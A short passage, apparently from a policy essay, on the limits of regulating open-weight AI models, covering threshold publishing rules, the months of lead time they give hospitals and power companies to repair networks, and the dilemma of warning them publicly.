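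The regulator can do the least about open-weight models. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a supervisor stationed at a developer can't oversee a model that anyone can download, and that nobody can recall the copies. A threshold rule could forbid A, B and C from publishing a model above the threshold, but a foreign developer might publish an equally capable one a few months later. The restriction would then have given hospitals and power companies those months to repair their networks. They can use the time only if the regulator has warned them, but a public warning would also alert the developers who are catching up.
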